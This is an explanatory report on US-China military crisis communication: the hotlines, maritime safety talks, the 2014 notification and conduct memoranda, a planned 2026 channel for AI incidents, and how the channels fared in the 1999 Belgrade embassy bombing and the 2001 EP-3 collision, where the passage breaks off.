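# US-China military talks and AI risk talks as tools of crisis management

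## What is a crisis channel, and what is it for?

A crisis channel is any standing arrangement through which two governments or their militaries can reach each other to prevent or contain an emergency. The United States and China have several: telephone lines, written agreements on how ships and aircraft should behave, and annual meetings. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a line for serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). "Crisis" has a fairly narrow meaning here. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, limits the word to events in which leaders see a threat to basic interests or values, feel pressed for time, and face a higher chance of military conflict or of major political or economic damage.

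An American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter following it could collide over disputed water off the Chinese coast, in airspace that Washington considers international, and both could crash. A collision in 2001 began much like this, though the American plane managed to land. In the first hours, Washington would need to know whether its crew was alive, who was looking for them, and whether Chinese forces would let American rescuers in. Beijing would need to know whether the American pilot had turned into the fighter on purpose, whether the flight was part of something larger, and what the American ships heading for the crash site would do when they arrived. Each government would have little information beyond its own forces' reports.

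The two sides would probably start from different questions. The Quincy Institute manual draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues between Americans and Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. These suggest that Chinese leaders begin with blame and context: who caused the event, whether it could plausibly be an accident, how close it was to Chinese territory or a major political date, whether the other side's actions look excessive for the stakes, and whether a third country such as Japan acted at about the same time and place. Americans tend to go straight to solving the problem. This evidence is limited because people in a simulation are not serving leaders, and the manual acknowledges that outsiders understand the real Chinese process poorly. But if the pattern holds, an American call in the first hour would reach Chinese officials who have not yet decided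 what they think happened.

### Four kinds of arrangement

A hotline is a prepared connection between two offices, with agreed equipment and procedures, so that nobody has to work out in an emergency whom to call. Calls between the American and Chinese militaries are slower than the popular image of an instantly answered red telephone suggests. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, the staffs give notice of a call, agree to hold it, and then schedule it before the two principals talk.

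Under a notification agreement, each side tells the other in advance about actions that might cause alarm, such as a large exercise or a change of military policy. The two sides give these notices when there is no crisis, because an exercise that the other side expects is less likely to look like preparation for an attack.

Rules of conduct set out how ships and aircraft should act when they meet, and a pilot can follow them without a call between capitals. The Congressional Research Service's brief *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) groups such rules with notification agreements as confidence-building measures, meaning agreed practices that lower suspicion without limiting weapons. The two defense ministries signed one voluntary memorandum of each type in 2014. Officials on both sides have called the conduct rules effective, but the Pentagon continued to publicize unsafe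 encounters, including at least nine between American and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea from March to May 2020.

Regular dialogues are held on a fixed schedule, which makes them far too slow for an emergency. Officers use them to review past encounters, argue about them and maintain the other arrangements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two militaries reviewed a year's experience with the conduct rules at their annual maritime safety session in Shanghai in November 2026. Meetings are also easy to cancel, because either side can simply stay away.

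War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* divides the US-Chinese mechanisms differently, into diplomatic channels, leadership hotlines and military protocols. The first group includes contacts between embassies and foreign ministries. The Quincy Institute manual argues that the two governments have neglected such civilian contacts in favor of military procedures. The planned channel for AI incidents falls somewhere between a hotline and a notification agreement. Both governments call it a communication channel, but the proposal that Lim and Kok (2026) described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, a few days before the announcement, was for a system of notifying each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

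### What a channel does in an emergency

After the collision, the other side's account can help a government find out what happened. It will be self-serving, but it may include facts that radar can't show, such as whether a Chinese ship has already picked up survivors. The Quincy Institute manual says that lower-level Chinese officers tend to delay or withhold bad news for fear of punishment, and that China's leaders probably worked from limited and distorted information in 2001. A separate American account would at least give those leaders something to check their own reports against. They may be better informed now, since Chinese insiders have said that senior civilian leaders would probably have live video from the site of an incident.

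Conveying intentions is harder. The United States would send ships and aircraft to search for the crew, and it might put other forces on alert as a precaution. Beijing could mistake those movements for the start of an attack. A call can offer the innocent explanation, but Chinese leaders may give that explanation little weight. According to the manual, they have tended to treat American force movements as the most credible signal and may discount diplomatic messages that contradict them. American leaders, in turn, may dismiss early Chinese warnings as bluffs when no military move accompanies them. A message is therefore most useful when the other side can see the forces doing what the caller describes.

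Practical steps require the least trust. The two sides have to agree on which ships search which areas, how they will avoid one another, and who takes the survivors home. But the wording of a request could still matter. In simulations, Chinese players separated humanitarian questions from questions of sovereignty. They would allow foreigners to search for downed personnel, but not to recover an aircraft or a vessel from an area that China regards as its own. An American official who asked for permission to "search and recover" would be combining an easy request with a very hard one, while a request about the crew alone might be approved quickly.

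### Four sources of danger

How much a crisis channel can do depends on where the danger comes from. It may come from an accident, or from a misreading, where one government acts on a false belief about what the other is up to. A government may also apply pressure short of war, deliberately raising the risk so that the other side gives way. Or it may choose war because its leaders have concluded that fighting is better than the alternatives.

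The case for crisis channels is strongest for accidents and misreadings. Neither government gains from a collision that neither wanted, so both have a use for accurate information, which can correct false beliefs. The two sides agree on this much. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said, as an American officer could, that regular dialogue reduces miscalculation and friction, and that emergency communication helps keep an unexpected incident from growing. A channel only helps if someone answers and is willing to believe the caller.

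The two governments disagree about deliberate pressure, in which one side uses risk to influence the other, and each believes the other is the one doing it. Washington points to intercepts, in which Chinese aircraft approach American ones to identify, follow or deter them. The US military documented more than 180 that it called coercive and risky between 2021 and 2023, more than in the decade before, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S., Chinese Military Officials Resume Talks*. Beijing objects to the American flights themselves. Anything that makes such encounters safer also makes the flights easier to continue, which is the main reason China is suspicious of hotlines. The Jamestown Foundation article cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, for the view that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines would embolden American surveillance close to their coast. Fortune (2023)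 said more bluntly that Chinese leaders see the hotline as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

Some American skeptics have a similar doubt for a different reason. In Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*, Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum cite the *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2020 Chinese military textbook that recommends shows of force during a crisis and, if these fail, limited combat to keep the crisis from growing. They infer that Beijing would use a hotline to assign blame and to delay until its bargaining position was as strong as possible. If they are right, adding hotlines would mostly create false hope.

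A decent answer to both kinds of skeptic is that a government applying pressure usually wants to keep it below the level of war, and may need help to do so. War on the Rocks explains Beijing's willingness to sign crisis agreements with Washington this way. China's leaders do not want to risk a major escalation unless they feel able to raise and lower tensions at will, and they lack that confidence against the United States. They are more confident against weaker countries, and give their forces more freedom to act. On this reading, a channel leaves the pressure in place but can stop it from going further than anyone planned.

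The disagreement about pressure also shapes what the two sides want to talk about. American officials prefer to discuss procedures for containing a crisis once it has begun. Chinese officials want to discuss prevention, by which they mean the American policies they believe cause crises. The Quincy Institute manual treats this difference as one of the main reasons official talks have made little progress, and proposes handling the two subjects in separate but linked forums.

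A crisis channel can do little to stop a government that has deliberately chosen war. Crisis management, as the manual defines it, assumes that neither side is seeking a military conflict, and a government that has chosen war might even use the line to deceive. How often a war would begin with such a deliberate choice remains in dispute. Both militaries see advantages in moving first and fast, so one might strike because it believed the other was about to. A call could in principle correct that belief if it were mistaken, though a leader at that moment would be unlikely to put much faith in the enemy's reassurance.

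Real events will not always fit under one heading. The manual gives examples of Chinese naval and air units making provocative or unauthorized maneuvers that their leaders may not have intended. A fighter that comes too close without orders looks like pressure to the American pilot, but Beijing may see it as closer to an accident. One purpose of a crisis channel is to find out which it was.

### Where the two militaries meet, and who may speak

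American and Chinese forces encounter each other mainly in three places. The first is the Taiwan Strait, which separates China from Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and that buys arms from the United States. The Quincy Institute manual ranks the strait as the most dangerous flash point. In the South China Sea, the US Navy sails and flies through areas where the United States rejects Chinese claims. In the East China Sea, China disputes a group of islands with Japan, an American ally. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide these waters between two regional headquarters. The Eastern Theater Command handles Taiwan and the East China Sea, and the Southern Theater Command handles the South China Sea. A single American headquarters in Hawaii covers all three areas.

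The American commander in Hawaii can call a foreign counterpart, but a PLA officer usually needs clearance from the political leadership first. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body. Morris and Marcrum write in the Pacific Forum paper that senior officers may speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after party leaders have approved what they will say. According to an article by the American Foreign Policy Council, an official who answers a call without approval risks saying something the party has not authorized, so it is safer not to answer. When conversations do take place, they can be stiff. The Diplomat's *Why China's Military Needs a New Communication Playbook* (2025) compares them to an automated customer-service line that keeps giving the wrong answer.

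Chinese officials have to report an incident up the chain before they can receive clearance. According to the Quincy Institute manual, front-line forces would probably report a military incident to their theater command, which would inform the military's office for international cooperation, which would in turn inform the party's foreign affairs commission. The head of that commission's office would then probably decide whether President Xi Jinping needs to know. The two countries' defense posts also do not match well. The US secretary of defense commands forces under the president, but his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission when the Jamestown Foundation article appeared in 2024, and his work was largely diplomatic.

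Silence from Beijing is therefore hard to interpret. The Quincy Institute manual warns Americans not to take it for hostility, since Chinese leaders may still be agreeing among themselves on what happened. The Jamestown Foundation article treats it as deliberate and even mildly reassuring, a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. An unanswered call fits both explanations equally well, so an American official in the first hour would have no good way to choose between them, and wrongly assuming the second could be dangerous.

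### Timeline, 1998 to December 2026

- 1998: The two countries conclude the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers review safety at sea and in the air.
- 1999: NATO mistakenly bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and military contacts suffer, as Kan (2008) recounts in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.
- 2001: An American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan Island.
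- 2006: The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of senior defense officials, begin.
- April 2008: US defense secretary Robert Gates makes the first test call on the Defense Telephone Link, an event covered by Baker (2008), in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*.
- 2010: The PLA announces a suspension of contacts over US arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2013).
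- 2014: The defense ministries sign memoranda on notification and on rules of behavior, and extend both in 2015.
- 2018: Beijing limits contacts after a US arms sale to Taiwan and US sanctions on a PLA department.
- October 2020: The two militaries hold their first working group on crisis communications.
- August 2022: Beijing suspends military talks after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan.
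- February 2023: After US forces shoot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing turns down a call between defense chiefs, an episode that RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* examines.
- November 2023: The presidents agree to restore military contacts; policy talks follow in January 2024, as Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.
- May 2024: The two governments hold their first talks on AI risks, in Geneva.
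- September 2024: The US Indo-Pacific commander and the PLA's Southern Theater commander speak by video, a call noted by The Watch.
- November 2024: The presidents affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2024: China's defense minister declines to meet his US counterpart, as Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.
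- May 2026: At a summit in Beijing the presidents endorse a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase discussed in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.
- August 31 to September 2, 2026: The US Pacific commander and the PLA's Eastern Theater commander hold their first bilateral meeting, at a conference in Canada, according to 鄭 (2026), in *美太平洋司令會晤解放軍東部戰區司令*.
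- September 2026: The governments announce an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.
- November 2–3, 2026: The crisis communications working group holds its fourth session, in Washington, as Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) confirms.
- November 18–20, 2026: Officers hold the annual maritime safety session in Shanghai.

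## Which military channels do the two countries have, and how do they work?

Eight arrangements link the two armed forces, counting the hotline between the presidents. The governments added them between the late 1990s and 2023, and some depend on others. For example, the procedure for using the defense ministries' hotline is an annex to a memorandum about notifications, and officers review the 2014 conduct rules at a meeting that dates from 1998.

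| Channel | Who takes part | How often | What it covers | What the parties commit to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline (late 1990s) | The two presidents | As needed | Any subject | A means of contact | Contact between the militaries themselves |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, or MMCA (1998) | Officers under an admiral or general, with civilian officials | Yearly, plus working groups and special meetings | Safety at sea and in the air | Consultation, with three months' notice to leave | Instructions for crews; enforcement |
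| Defense Policy Coordination Talks (2006) | Senior defense officials below minister | Roughly yearly | Defense policy; review of notifications and calls | Discussion | Contact during an emergency |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Defense chiefs or other senior officials | On request | Crises and routine business | A voluntary procedure for calls | A permanently staffed line |
| Notification memorandum (2014, annex added 2015) | The two defense ministries | As events arise, with a yearly review | Policy changes, exercise observers, crisis calls | Nothing binding | Any duty to announce exercises or missile launches |
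| Rules of Behavior (2014, annex added 2015) | Crews of military ships and aircraft | At each encounter, with a yearly review | Distance, radio calls, actions to avoid | Nothing binding | Coast guards; emergency landings; where forces may operate |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group (2020) | Defense officials and colonels | Four sessions by November 2026 | How to communicate in a crisis | Discussion | Contact during an emergency |
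| Theater commander contacts (2023) | The US Indo-Pacific commander and two PLA theater commanders | By arrangement | Operations in the western Pacific | Calls that the presidents agreed to arrange | A dependable crisis line |

### The hotlines

President Bill Clinton, speaking beside his Chinese counterpart Jiang Zemin, said the direct line between the two presidents would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to the Pacific Forum paper on hotlines. The line's big advantage is that China's top leader can speak without anyone's clearance. It is less suited to the first hours after a collision, when the news may not yet have reached him.

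The Pentagon wanted its own direct telephone line to China's military, which American officials first suggested in 2003, according to Solar Daily. They were still asking two years later, when one of them said the Chinese had set aside the idea of a permanently manned link, as reported in DefenceTalk's *US presses China to install military-to-military crisis hotline* (2005). President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and that conversation boosted the talks, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. On February 29, 2008, the two sides signed an agreement in Shanghai that gave China its first direct military telephone link with another country. The U.S. Department of State later published the text in its series of treaties and other international acts as *Telecommunication* (2012), which suggests that Washington saw the agreement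 as more than a political understanding. In the first call, which was brief and mostly ceremonial, Gates congratulated Liang Guanglie on his promotion to defense minister, Baker reported.

A call on the link starts with paperwork. The two ministries wrote down the steps in September 2015 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex to the 2014 notification memorandum.

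1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It names the caller and the person he or she hopes to reach, gives the reason for the call, and suggests a date and time with an alternative. It also specifies secure voice, video or an ordinary phone line.
2. In normal times the proposal should arrive 48 hours before the call. In a crisis, either side may ask for a call without advance notice.
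3. The other side should reply in writing, yes or no, within 24 hours.
4. The staffs settle who will speak and when. If the requested official is unavailable during a crisis, they may propose someone else. If no time suits both principals, either side may delegate the call to a lower-ranking official.
5. The two officials talk, preferably within 48 hours of the original proposal. If the secure link is down, the staffs should consider a non-secure one.
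6. Once a year, officials from both ministries go over all the proposed calls and discuss the circumstances of each.

The exception for crises removes the 48 hours' notice, but the annex sets no shorter deadline for the reply. After a midair collision, Beijing could take most of a day to answer, then decline, and still have followed the procedure. The mechanism is also voluntary, so even a late answer would break no obligation. The Independent reported a longer response time under the 2008 agreement, of 48 hours or more.

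On a permanently staffed line, a duty officer would answer at any hour, take down the message and pass it on, without anyone first having to find a minister or agree on what he could say. The caller would at least know that the message had arrived. Lyle Morris, who co-wrote the Pacific Forum paper, is generally doubtful about hotlines with China, but he told the news site Semafor that even this much would be a win (*US set to discuss a new military communications channel with Beijing*). In his example, the American commander in the Pacific describes what he sees and what he is about to do, and the PLA merely confirms receipt. The Defense Telephone Link has not filled that role. According to the Pacific Forum paper, it is used regularly, but only for routine business.

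In November 2023 the two presidents announced that their countries would arrange phone calls between regional commanders. The participants are the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the commanders of the PLA's Southern and Eastern Theater Commands, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024) readout of a later call between defense officials. These officers command the forces that would be involved in a collision, so they could settle practical matters, such as which ships search where, more easily than two ministers could. But a PLA commander still needs clearance to speak. The Watch concluded that the commanders' first call in September 2024, and policy and maritime talks in 2024 and 2025, had still not produced a reliable crisis link.

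### The regular meetings

The MMCA has the most detailed rules of any of the meetings. US defense secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on January 19, 1998. Under the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998), delegations meet every year for two or three days, and the countries take turns as host. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes civilians from the defense and foreign ministries as well as officers who work at sea. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) announced that a video session in December 2021 would include its own staff, representatives of the Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces, and members of the PLA's navy and air force.

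The suggested subjects are practical ones, such as search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, how to interpret the rules of navigation, and how to avoid accidents. Working groups of experts study questions in more depth and report to the annual meeting. The agreement also allows special meetings on a particular concern. This is the only provision that could be of much use soon after an incident, but both sides must agree to meet.

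The two sides also set the agenda for ordinary meetings by consensus, so either can keep a subject off it. They may publish an agreed summary but keep the details private, to encourage frank discussion. The agreement imposes only light obligations. The parties "shall encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" their consultations, and a party that cannot attend must notify the other in writing. Either may leave the agreement on three months' notice. The text contains no rules on how a captain or pilot should behave and no penalty for dangerous conduct.

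For a long time the meetings achieved little. Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst, called them relatively fruitless in The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), because the two sides started from different principles and talked past each other. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, described the agreement as essentially moribund until Xi came to power in late 2012. She thought the Rules of Behavior revived it by giving officers something specific to discuss. The meetings were still taking place in November 2026, when the officers agreed on topics for the next year's working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

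The Defense Policy Coordination Talks deal with policy rather than how ships are handled at sea. Since 2014, colonels or civilians of similar rank have also met immediately before each round to review the past year's notifications and hotline calls and write a joint report for the senior officials.

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group has the narrowest subject, which is how the two militaries would reach each other in an emergency. In November 2026, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the Chinese side. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Pentagon calls the group annual, though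 the November session was only its fourth in six years. The group would be a natural place to shorten the 24-hour deadline for answering a call request, but nobody would use it to handle an emergency.

### The notification memorandum

The two memoranda of November 2014 followed a near miss that August, when a Chinese fighter came within about 30 feet of an American P-8 patrol plane east of Hainan Island and rolled over the top of it. Eight weeks of negotiation followed, including five weeklong meetings, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon* (2015), by Dutton and Erickson, both professors at the US Naval War College. Xi had already proposed such measures to President Barack Obama in 2013.

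Beijing had long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it seemed to cast China as an adversary, as the Soviet Union had once been. According to a press summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Beijing changed its position because both governments concluded that they could not reconcile their views of the law of the sea, but also could not let an accidental encounter derail the whole relationship.

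The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) provides for less than its title suggests. Under the first annex, each ministry intends to brief the other on new defense policies, strategy papers and major speeches, sometimes before they become public. Either side may ask to meet the people who wrote a document. The second annex covers invitations to observe exercises. The host should send an invitation at least eight weeks ahead and chooses what the visitors will see. It also needs the consent of any co-hosting country. A 2015 annex added the procedure for hotline calls.

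Dutton and Erickson point out that neither side has to give advance notice of an exercise, only to invite observers where it considers that appropriate. The Pentagon also hoped for an annex on ballistic missile launches, but the 2014 memorandum did not include one. The memorandum therefore leaves out some of the events that would cause the most alarm. Notice of a missile test is more urgent than notice of a new white paper, because an unannounced test can look like an attack for several minutes.

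The memorandum has no time limit, and either side can end it by written notice. Each side promises not to share the other's notifications with third parties without permission, so outsiders have little way to judge how well the arrangement works.

### The Rules of Behavior

The other 2014 memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), is addressed to crews. It mostly restates the agreements its preamble refers to, which are the international collision regulations for ships, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and a multilateral naval code from earlier in 2014. The original version covered only meetings between ships because negotiators ran out of time for the part on aircraft. The two sides added that part through the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)*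 (2015), which they signed on September 15 and 18, 2015. Glaser notes that a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane on September 15.

Neither the ship rules nor the air rules appear to set a minimum distance. Military ships should keep far enough apart to avoid the risk of collision, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy. Glaser explains that safe separation in the air depends on the circumstances. She considers this sensible, since a distance that is safe in clear weather might be too small in cloud, but it leaves split-second decisions to fighter pilots who may have little experience. It also lets each side honestly claim afterward that its pilot kept a safe distance.

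The air annex divides responsibility during an intercept. The pilot who approaches should maintain safe separation, and the pilot of the other aircraft should avoid reckless maneuvers. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, object strongly to the second duty. After the 2001 collision, China accused the slow American plane of turning into the fighter, and they argue that the new wording will help Beijing spread the blame again after another incident. Their objection is about how an inquiry would assign blame. As advice to pilots, the rule is hard to fault, since a sudden turn at close range is dangerous whoever makes it.

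Crews should talk to each other by radio, in English and on internationally accepted distress frequencies, and say who they are and what maneuver they intend. The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* quotes a clause against "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", and adds that there was no evidence that insults played a part in any recent encounter.

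A "prudent pilot" also has a list of things to avoid:

- restricting the other aircraft's ability to maneuver safely
- closing in at an uncontrolled speed
- using a laser in a way that could hurt people or damage equipment
- interfering with aircraft as they take off from or land on the other side's ships.

The exceptions are considerable. Kraska and Pedrozo note that the annex encourages radio contact but specifies no obligation to communicate. Several provisions apply only "if mission permits". Glaser gives the example of an American bomber crossing the zone in the East China Sea where China wants foreign aircraft to identify themselves. If the flight is meant to show that this is international airspace, the crew probably won't answer a Chinese interceptor. So the two crews may not talk to each other on the flights where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

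The rules also contain no provision for emergency landings, although the damaged American plane in 2001 had to land on Hainan. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* reports that China did not consider its coast guard covered by the 2014 memorandum. The rules do apply wherever the two militaries meet, and Dutton and Erickson wrote in 2015 that American and Chinese ships met most often in the Gulf of Aden.

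US and Chinese officers meet once a year under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) to review the previous year's incidents. They can compare accounts and complain, but the meeting has no judge and no means of enforcement.

The memorandum is voluntary. Valencia quotes it as "not intended to be binding under international law", and either side may discontinue it. It applies "without prejudice" to each government's policy on military activity off foreign coasts, so it covers how a ship or aircraft should behave when it meets another, but not whether either had a right to be there.

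American specialists disagree about whether the annex helps. Kraska and Pedrozo, who have both taught law at the Naval War College, think it does harm. The Chicago Convention is a binding treaty, but under the annex the two sides only "should" act consistently with it, and they believe this weaker word dilutes the existing duty. Dutton and Erickson, at the same college, think the annex usefully reinforces the rules. They argue that American crews already followed them, while China has now publicly accepted a standard to which its neighbors can also hold it. The second view seems stronger on the law, because a voluntary memorandum cannot cancel a treaty. Kraska and Pedrozo's concern still has some merit, because a government that wants to excuse a dangerous intercept now has one more document to quote selectively.

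### The naval code of 2014

The multilateral code mentioned in the preamble is the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a handbook for ships and naval aircraft that meet unexpectedly. China, the United States and other Western Pacific countries adopted it in April 2014 at a naval meeting in Qingdao, China. A draft described in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* included colored flare signals and a list of English terms. The code also has instructions for when a ship becomes disabled, according to MarineLink.

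Like the bilateral rules, CUES sets no fixed safe distance. It lists factors a commander should consider when choosing one, and *CUESの関連規定* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, reproduces the list. The factors include visibility, wind, currents, nearby fishing fleets, both sides' ability to maneuver, engine reliability, crew training, and how well the commander understands the other ship's intentions. A prudent commander should also avoid simulating an attack, such as by pointing guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other side, and should not shine lights into a bridge or cockpit.

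CUES is voluntary too. It covers naval forces from many countries, while the 2015 air annex applies only to the United States and China and covers all their military aircraft. American and Chinese warships had practiced the CUES procedures together several times by September 2015, but Glaser found no plans for the two air forces to practice the annex's procedures.

Valencia doubts that either set of rules addresses the main problem. Many encounters off the Chinese coast are planned. A Chinese pilot approaches an American patrol plane to show that it is unwelcome, and the American crew may well expect him. Better radio procedure can make such encounters safer, but it will not make them friendly or prevent them.

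### The dispute over reconnaissance

Most of these encounters take place in or above China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a country controls fishing, minerals and other resources. The Chinese foreign ministry has said it opposes any military acts there without permission. General Fan Changlong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, demanded that the United States halt its "close-in" surveillance by air and sea.

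Many Chinese officers therefore regard safety rules as a partial remedy at best. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow at the PLA Academy of Military Science, welcomed the memorandum as practical guidance for the sailors and airmen who deal with one another every day. But he wrote that all the truly dangerous encounters had happened in China's economic zone because of American intelligence gathering, and that there would have been no incidents without it. A promise to keep a safe distance makes the flights easier to continue, and Zhou asked whether the PLA should keep its distance from a ship or plane that it believes is harming China. He insisted that the rules would not lead Beijing to "legalize" the surveillance. On this view, the proper remedy is for the United States to fly fewer missions, farther from the coast.

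The United States replies that its reconnaissance flights are lawful and that it intends to continue them. It interprets the law of the sea as giving a coastal state rights over the resources in its exclusive economic zone, while foreign navies and aircraft keep the same freedom of navigation and overflight there as on the high seas. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the US Navy, said "we'll continue to operate in international airspace". If the United States gave up flights because interceptors had made them dangerous, it would reward dangerous interceptions, and other coastal states might try them too. American officials also say that China is equally free to conduct reconnaissance off the American coast.

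Zhou finds this offer hypocritical. He notes that American fighters intercepted Russian aircraft 55 miles off Alaska in September 2014, but this point is weak because Washington objects only to dangerous intercepts. He also says that China has neither the means nor the intention to spy on the continental United States. That was already only partly true. Dutton and Erickson report that the Chinese navy carried out similar operations in the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2013 and 2014, and that US forces responded without aggressive maneuvers. Still, the United States flew far more of these missions than China did, so a formally equal right favored the American side in practice.

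The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't end the argument. China is a party to it, and the United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Both governments appeal to its requirement of "due regard" for the rights of others, and each thinks the other is failing to show it.

As a compromise, Valencia proposed voluntary guidelines for military and intelligence activity in foreign economic zones. They might, for example, distinguish between passive listening and active probing of a country's defenses. He expected resistance from the US military, which has the better technology and sees little reason to limit its use. Some Americans also disliked treating China as an equal by giving it the kind of agreement the United States once had with the Soviet Union. Guidelines would require China to tolerate some surveillance and the United States to give some up. In 2014,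 both governments had avoided those concessions by using the words "without prejudice".

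## What happened to the channels in past emergencies?

Five emergencies between 1999 and 2023 tested whether American and Chinese officials could reach each other. In three of them, Chinese officials declined American calls or left them unanswered for hours or days. Beijing may withhold contact to show displeasure, or Chinese officials may be unable to speak until the leadership has settled on a position.

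These explanations lead to different expectations. Officials who are waiting for clearance should be silent toward everyone at first, then start talking once their leaders agree on what to say. A government that is showing displeasure may talk freely to third countries and stay silent long after it has made up its mind. *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (Scobell and Wortzel, 2005) includes work by scholars who lean each way. Paul Godwin argued that in 1999 and 2001 Beijing prolonged the bargaining to win concessions, while avoiding a lasting break with Washington. Michael Swaine put more weight on the need for a small circle of leaders to reach consensus.

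### The embassy bombing, May 1999

Early on May 8, 1999, Beijing time, an American bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty embassy staff, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000). Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office but had the wrong location, an explanation Beijing did not accept.

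After the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton wanted to tell President Jiang Zemin directly that the bombing was a mistake. He also wanted help with the crowds that had trapped the US ambassador, James Sasser, inside his embassy in Beijing. The leaders' hotline, then less than two years old, went unused that weekend, according to Jim Mann's *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) in the Los Angeles Times. Clinton sent Jiang a letter on May 9 and apologized in public on May 10. That day the White House press secretary, Joe Lockhart, told reporters that Clinton would talk whenever Jiang was ready.

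Jiang took the call on the night of May 14, more than six days after the bombing. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation. Jiang noted the repeated apology, held NATO fully responsible, and asked Washington to publish its findings. An American envoy brought the findings to Beijing in June, and Chinese officials rejected them. The two governments then agreed in July on $4.5 million in compensation for the casualties and in December on $28 million for the damaged property.

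Displeasure explains most of this silence. The Chinese government issued a statement on the morning of the bombing, and a deputy foreign minister summoned Sasser that afternoon, so officials were clearly able to communicate. On May 10, Jiang also had what Mann called a pleasant chat with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Beijing postponed high-level military contacts with the United States the same day.

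The leadership may still have needed a few days to decide what it wanted. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan did not present China's four formal demands, which included an official apology and punishment of those responsible, until May 10. After that, indecision can hardly explain four more days without a call. An American official later called the delay inexplicable, in a statement published by the University of Southern California. Jiang's remarks on the phone may help explain it, because he mentioned Clinton's letter and Clinton's meeting earlier that day with the Chinese ambassador, where Clinton signed a book of condolence. Jiang was probably waiting until he could show an angry public enough American contrition.

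### The EP-3 collision, April 2001

On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. Beijing said that the American plane had suddenly veered into his jet. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) judged it more likely that Wang had miscalculated a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the American crew.

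Washington had already warned China of the danger through an existing channel. On December 28, 2000, it formally protested against aggressive intercepts. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Admiral Dennis Blair, who then headed US Pacific Command, recalls approving another warning a few weeks before the collision. He says the American defense attaché delivered it to Chinese officers, but he never learned whether it went any further than that meeting.

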